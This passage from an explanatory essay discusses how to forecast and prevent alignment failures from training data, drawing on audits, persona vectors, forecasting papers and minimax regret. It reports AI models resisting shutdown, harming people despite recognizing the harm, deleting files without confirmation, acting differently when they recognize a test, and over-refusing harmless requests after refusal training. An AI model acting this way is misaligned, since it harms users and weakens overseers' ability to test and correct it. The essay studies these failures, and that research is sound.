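*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea that values generally transfer poorly to new situations. Fourteen models did about equally well on a shopping task but differed almost threefold in how well they aligned with the task the user wanted done. Their alignment rankings were fairly similar across three quite different kinds of task, with an agreement of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 after adjusting for capability, so a model's alignment in one domain helps predict its alignment in another.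 But the ranking can stay the same even if every model gets worse on new tasks, and understanding a user's request is closer to a skill than refusing a harmful one is.

A model might learn to refuse fraud in conversation and to do accounts as an agent, then come across fraud while doing accounts. Soares's view predicts that it will do the accounts competently but refuse unreliably. If Millidge is right, the model should refuse whenever it recognizes the fraud, so most failures to refuse should happen because it didn't recognize it. Mythos 5 and the other models that attacked despite recognizing the harm are evidence against Millidge's prediction. Millidge could answer that training never properly instilled the value in those models, but the claim would then apply only to values that training has instilled, and developers would still need a way to tell which those are.

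The pessimists' prediction is harder to test because it mainly concerns systems that do not exist yet. Soares says he could change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he does not name the thresholds and hopes to recognize them when he sees them. He also admits that most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who doubt him now may keep doubting him until it is too late.

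When Byrnes wrote his review, he thought that publicly available models could not yet build significantly on their own discoveries. AI systems have since proved long-open mathematical results, but proof checkers can verify their work in mathematics, and nothing similar exists for business or law. Work without such checks would be a better test of Soares's prediction. Researchers could give successive models the same open-ended task and record how often each one makes mistakes and how often it breaks a rule that it can state correctly. If mistakes became rarer with each model but violations did not, that would support the prediction well before any sharp left turn. If both became rarer, even when the models found options that no earlier model had used, that would count somewhat against it.

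## Can failures be predicted from the training data?

Comparing successive models reveals a failure only after someone has built a model that fails. Developers would rather find it in the training data, which is easier to change. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent case that could have been caught this way. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset of business skills, and it turned out after release that this dataset had made the model more dishonest.

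A usable forecast would need a list of components, a record of which combinations training included, a model of the network's inductive bias, and a test on combinations that training left out. Brown and Young had all four for their mazes, where they used latent policy gradients to model inductive bias. For a language model, even listing the components and recording their combinations takes some care.

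### A coverage audit

Suppose a developer sorts an assistant's work into six request types (summarizing, translating, coding, giving advice, sending messages and deleting files), five languages (English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili) and four settings (chat, a coding tool, office software and unattended work). That makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations. Each combination needs a score for how readily the assistant should act without asking for confirmation.

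Under an additive rule, the scores have only 1 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 13 free values, which are a baseline and one value for each component after the first in its group. The scores of thirteen well-chosen combinations would therefore determine all 120.

If the right response depends on request and setting together, each of the 24 pairs needs its own value, and the languages add four more, for a total of 28. Training must then include all 24 pairs, because examples of other pairs give no information about a missing pair. One example of each pair is still not enough, since a learner could not separate the effect of the pair from the effect of the language. At least four more examples have to repeat a pair in another language, so that shared pairs link all five languages.

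| What the right response depends on | Free values | What training must include |
|---|---|---|
| Request, language and setting separately | 13 | 13 well-chosen combinations |
| Request and setting together, language separately | 28 | all 24 pairs, with the languages linked |
| All three together | 120 | every combination |

A test on new combinations can miss a gap in this coverage. Suppose the assistant should ask for confirmation only before deleting files during unattended work. Training includes the other 23 pairs in four languages, plus three of them in Swahili. A network that never asks for confirmation fits all 95 combinations. If the developer then tests it on the 20 remaining Swahili versions of those pairs, it gets every one right, even though all 20 are new to it. It will still delete files without asking during unattended work in all five languages.

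Testing 20 of the 120 combinations at random would only partly solve the problem, since about 40 per cent of such samples include none of the five that fail. Even a test of all 120 would give a reassuring average of 96 per cent. A test with one example of each pair needs only 24 combinations and always includes one that fails.

The calculation also shows when an audit is practical. Ten attributes with five values each make about 9.8 million combinations but only 1,125 pairs. A rule that depends on nothing larger than pairs has 761 free values. However, the developer must be right about which attributes matter and that the rule doesn't depend on larger combinations of them.

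The assumption in the second row that language is separate may not fully hold. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the internal directions that represent the assistant's character in different languages. Average similarity to the English direction was 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.713 for those with little. This is a reason to test the important pairs in several languages, though it does not show that the assistant behaves differently in Swahili.

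### Can a reader foresee the effect?

The simplest way to predict failures is to read the training data. Ye and colleagues deliberately made this hard by searching automatically for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. The search produced 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, for eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown and acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

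Twenty-one machine learning researchers read some of these datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because most datasets cause several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent, but this overstates how well it predicted each dataset's effects, because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets in the study made more common. If only the behaviour the search targeted counts as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

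In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a different task, in which many of the datasets have no such effect. They wrote over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a particular failure clearly more common. The final test used new datasets and models stronger than any in the forecasters' training data. The failure appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases.

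The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448.

Chen and colleagues did better, with 0.801, by dividing up the problem. A language model inspects the dataset and rates how coherently it would push a model towards each failure. A simple formula then combines four numbers:

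- the rating for the failure in question
- the highest rating for any failure
- how often this failure appeared in other fine-tuning runs
- how often the target model already showed it before fine-tuning

The formula depended much more on the highest rating for any failure than on the rating for the failure being predicted. One would expect this if bad examples change a shared character.

The forecasts were modestly more accurate than always answering "22 per cent", with an average squared error of 0.134 compared with about 0.17. Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a public collection of chat data. Models trained on the remaining data usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but in simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

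### Measuring the data with the model

A dataset's effect also depends on how the network represents it, which reading the data doesn't reveal. Anthropic researchers introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to measure this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method averages a model's internal activity separately over answers that show a trait and answers that don't, then subtracts one average from the other.

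To forecast a trait, researchers run a new dataset through the model before training and measure how far the dataset's answers lie along the persona vector. Suppose the model's activity consists of two numbers, averaging (1, 2) for neutral answers and (4, 6) for sycophantic ones. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), with length 5. If a dataset averages (2.5, 4), it differs from neutral by (1.5, 2), a distance of 2.5 in the same direction. The dataset is therefore halfway between neutral and sycophantic, and training on it should make the model more sycophantic.

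The forecast covers only traits that someone has thought to measure. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to two sets of training documents that taught the same false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two sets for every fact, and according to the paper, the same signal should not be expected from documents written in another style.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, summarize the data without choosing traits in advance. They average the untrained model's internal activity over the whole dataset, add that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions, and see how the answers change. They tried this on datasets that cause a preference without openly mentioning it. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

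| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but it greatly underestimated one change and got the direction of another wrong. Adding the average more strongly doesn't fix the underestimate, because the model soon produces nonsense. The researchers also tried several strengths and reported the best result, but a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance which strength would work best.

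Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, forecast the effects of preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Their theory is an additive rule for probabilities. If the preference depends on several independent concepts, then ideally

log(new probability of an answer) = log(old probability) + (1/β)·(log c1 + log c2 + …) + constant.

Here c1, c2 and so on measure how well the answer matches each concept, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. A concept that is more common in preferred answers should therefore become more common after training.

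Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in the activity of a Llama model, then compared their forecasts with the changes that training produced. R² was 0.9 for concepts across the whole dataset and 0.58 for particular concepts in answers to particular kinds of prompt. The second kind of forecast resembles the pairs in the audit, and many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. Using this method, the researchers found that the dataset rewarded some unsafe answers, and the model became less safe after training on it. But the R² values were calculated on prompts from the training dataset, so they don't show whether the forecasts would be accurate in new situations.

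### From a measured domain to an unmeasured one

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast behaviour in one domain from behaviour in another. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured how often the same trait appeared in others. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain),

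where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. If α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, for instance, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time should give unsafe advice about home repairs 31 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84 per cent, the other should rise to 62.

In each of 14 comparisons between domains, a single line fitted all five models with an R² of about 0.9 or more. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. Fitting the line also requires models already tested in both domains, so it cannot predict behaviour in a domain nobody has tested.

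Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved models along the same line, so these changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned. Updating only the last three layers made the line flatter. When the new domain was home repairs, the slope β was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Training can therefore partly confine unsafe advice to the original domain without suppressing it there, but this did not work for sycophancy.

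It is uncertain how well failures can be predicted from the data alone. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with only 1.7 billion weights, yet 72 per cent of the datasets had the intended effect on all five other models they tried. The figure was 53 per cent for datasets that had fooled every automated reader in a multiple-choice test. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the effect of the data depended more strongly on the model. The same fine-tuning on insecure code made some saved versions from a pretraining run more misaligned and others slightly safer. A forecast for one version may therefore be wrong for a later one.

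### Filling the gaps

Even an imperfect forecast can help developers choose which examples to add. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours of an open model, Tülu 3, to accidental pairings in its training data. In about 250 training examples, the user asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response was to reject the premise. After training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

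The wording of the question and the false premise had appeared together in the training data, like red and cross in the mazes. When Murray and colleagues added questions with the same wording and a true premise, the model rejected fewer true facts. Removing the original questions also reduced these errors. In all these experiments, the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims.

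Refusal training can leave a similar gap. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to refuse requests for political persuasion. Its refusal rate for these requests rose from 9 to 85 per cent, but its refusal rate for harmless requests on a separate test also rose, from 2 to 74 per cent. In another experiment, they used pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. Wrongful refusals on new pairs fell from 33 to 4 per cent, while correct refusals fell only from 92 to 88 per cent.

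The choice of examples can matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the harmless parts of harmful requests and builds ordinary requests around them. Training on 248 such examples balanced safety and helpfulness better than training on about 22,000 general ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more diverse safety data did not consistently help models that screen for misbehaviour detect unfamiliar kinds of failure. As in the red-cross mazes, extra examples help only if the rival rules give different answers to them.

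### Searching for situations that reveal the goal

*Minimax regret* training searches for such examples automatically. An agent's *regret* in a situation is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets. Suppose a designer wants an agent to go to crosses of any colour, and one training maze in a hundred contains a blue cross and a red ring instead of a red cross. An agent that goes to red things gets a reward of 1 in the other 99 mazes and 0 in this one. Its average reward is 0.99, so training that stops once the average is within 0.05 of the best possible may produce this agent. But its regret in the unusual maze is 1, the highest possible.

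In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove one theorem about training for average reward and another about minimax regret training. If training gets within ε of the best average reward, and at most a share ε of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, the agent may pursue the substitute perfectly. Minimax regret training minimizes the agent's regret in the worst case. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret in every level, so an agent within ε of this ideal has at most ε regret in each level, and at most ε on average however the mix of levels changes.

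In practice, a second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and makes the agent train on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10 per cent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. With every version of the regret method, 1 per cent was enough. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible reward in each, worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

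Without that knowledge, the program has to estimate the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent has earned in a level. This failed in a game with keys and chests, where ordinary training outperformed one version of the regret method. Levels with few chests would have revealed that the agent overvalued keys, but agents rarely did well in them by chance. The program therefore underestimated the best possible reward in those levels and chose them too rarely.

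The program can also choose only levels that it can find or create. Even if it can create a level that reveals the agent's goal, the reward in that level has to be correct. For example, a program could generate many requests to delete files, but someone would still have to decide when the assistant should ask before deleting.

### Broader training for language models

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural network researcher, proposes adding the decisions that matter most for safety to the training data. In one scenario, a user gives a persuasive argument for copying the model's weights outside the developer's control. In others, the model concludes that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions, or realizes that it could influence people to run the world in a way most of them would prefer. Developers would vary the details, length and context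 of these scenarios and reward the responses they want.

The essay compares training data to an island. If the data includes forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is like a lake, surrounded by familiar cases. A fork with six tines is in a bay, beyond the training data in only one respect. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is out at sea, and going from a chatbot to running the world would be at least that far. The essay proposes adding data to fill in the lakes and extend the shore.

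No experiment has tested the whole proposal, and the essay identifies a way it could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, the effect of a little extra training to say it would never seek power may not last once the model reasons carefully about its goals.

Developers can also broaden the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered a model's misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. OpenAI got weaker results with similar documents, which suggests that the improvement may depend on how closely the test resembles the documents.

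### What if nobody knows the components?

A coverage audit depends on its list of components, and nobody has a reliable list for real data. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unnecessary computer code when a request used formal words such as "elucidate". In its training data, 85 per cent of that word's roughly 2,000 appearances were in a single set of programming problems. Few designers would have listed formal vocabulary as a component of coding. Models can also merge things that people separate, as some maze agents did with yellow and green.

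A longer list produces more pairs than any developer could cover. Murray and colleagues had a language model describe each of Tülu 3's 940,000 training prompts with ten attributes, then sorted the attributes into 25,000 groups, which form about 312 million pairs. Each prompt's ten attributes make 45 pairs, so the dataset could include at most 42 million different pairs, less than 14 per cent of the total. Most of the missing pairs probably don't matter. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a failure and searching for the attributes that go with similar answers in the training data, but this works only after someone has noticed the failure.

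Interpretability researchers reply that the list can come from the model. Bhalla and colleagues did not choose their concepts in advance and found some that few people would have looked for, such as a tendency to add links to answers on sensitive topics. *Patterning* (2026) works backwards from the desired generalization to the training data that would produce it. It measures how the internal structures that form in a network respond to changes in the data, then gives more or less weight to particular examples.

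Researchers have mostly shown that these methods can recover some components, which does not establish that the methods find every component. Researchers often check interpretability tools on models in which they have planted a known behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that how easily the tools find the behaviour depends strongly on the training method and on how the researchers generated the data. Success with planted behaviours may therefore be weak evidence that the tools can find behaviours that arise by accident.

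### When the model recognizes the test

Some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test, as the replays of the Mythos 5 incident suggested. For these models, whether the situation looks like a test is another component. It doubles the 120 combinations in the audit to 240, and ordinary tests cover only the 120 that look like tests. A model that asks for confirmation only in those cases can pass all 120 tests and still delete files without asking in real use.

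Developers may strengthen this component without meaning to. Bhalla and colleagues found that their Llama model became more likely to recognize questions from well-known test sets after training on the preference data.

Forecasting failures from the training data does not require testing the new model, but forecasters still have to learn from the results of earlier models. Chen and colleagues took theirs from multiple-choice tests. If those models had hidden a failure during testing, the forecaster would have learned to rate the data as safe. Chen and colleagues suggest using simulations of real use instead, which would help only if the models could not distinguish the simulations from real use.
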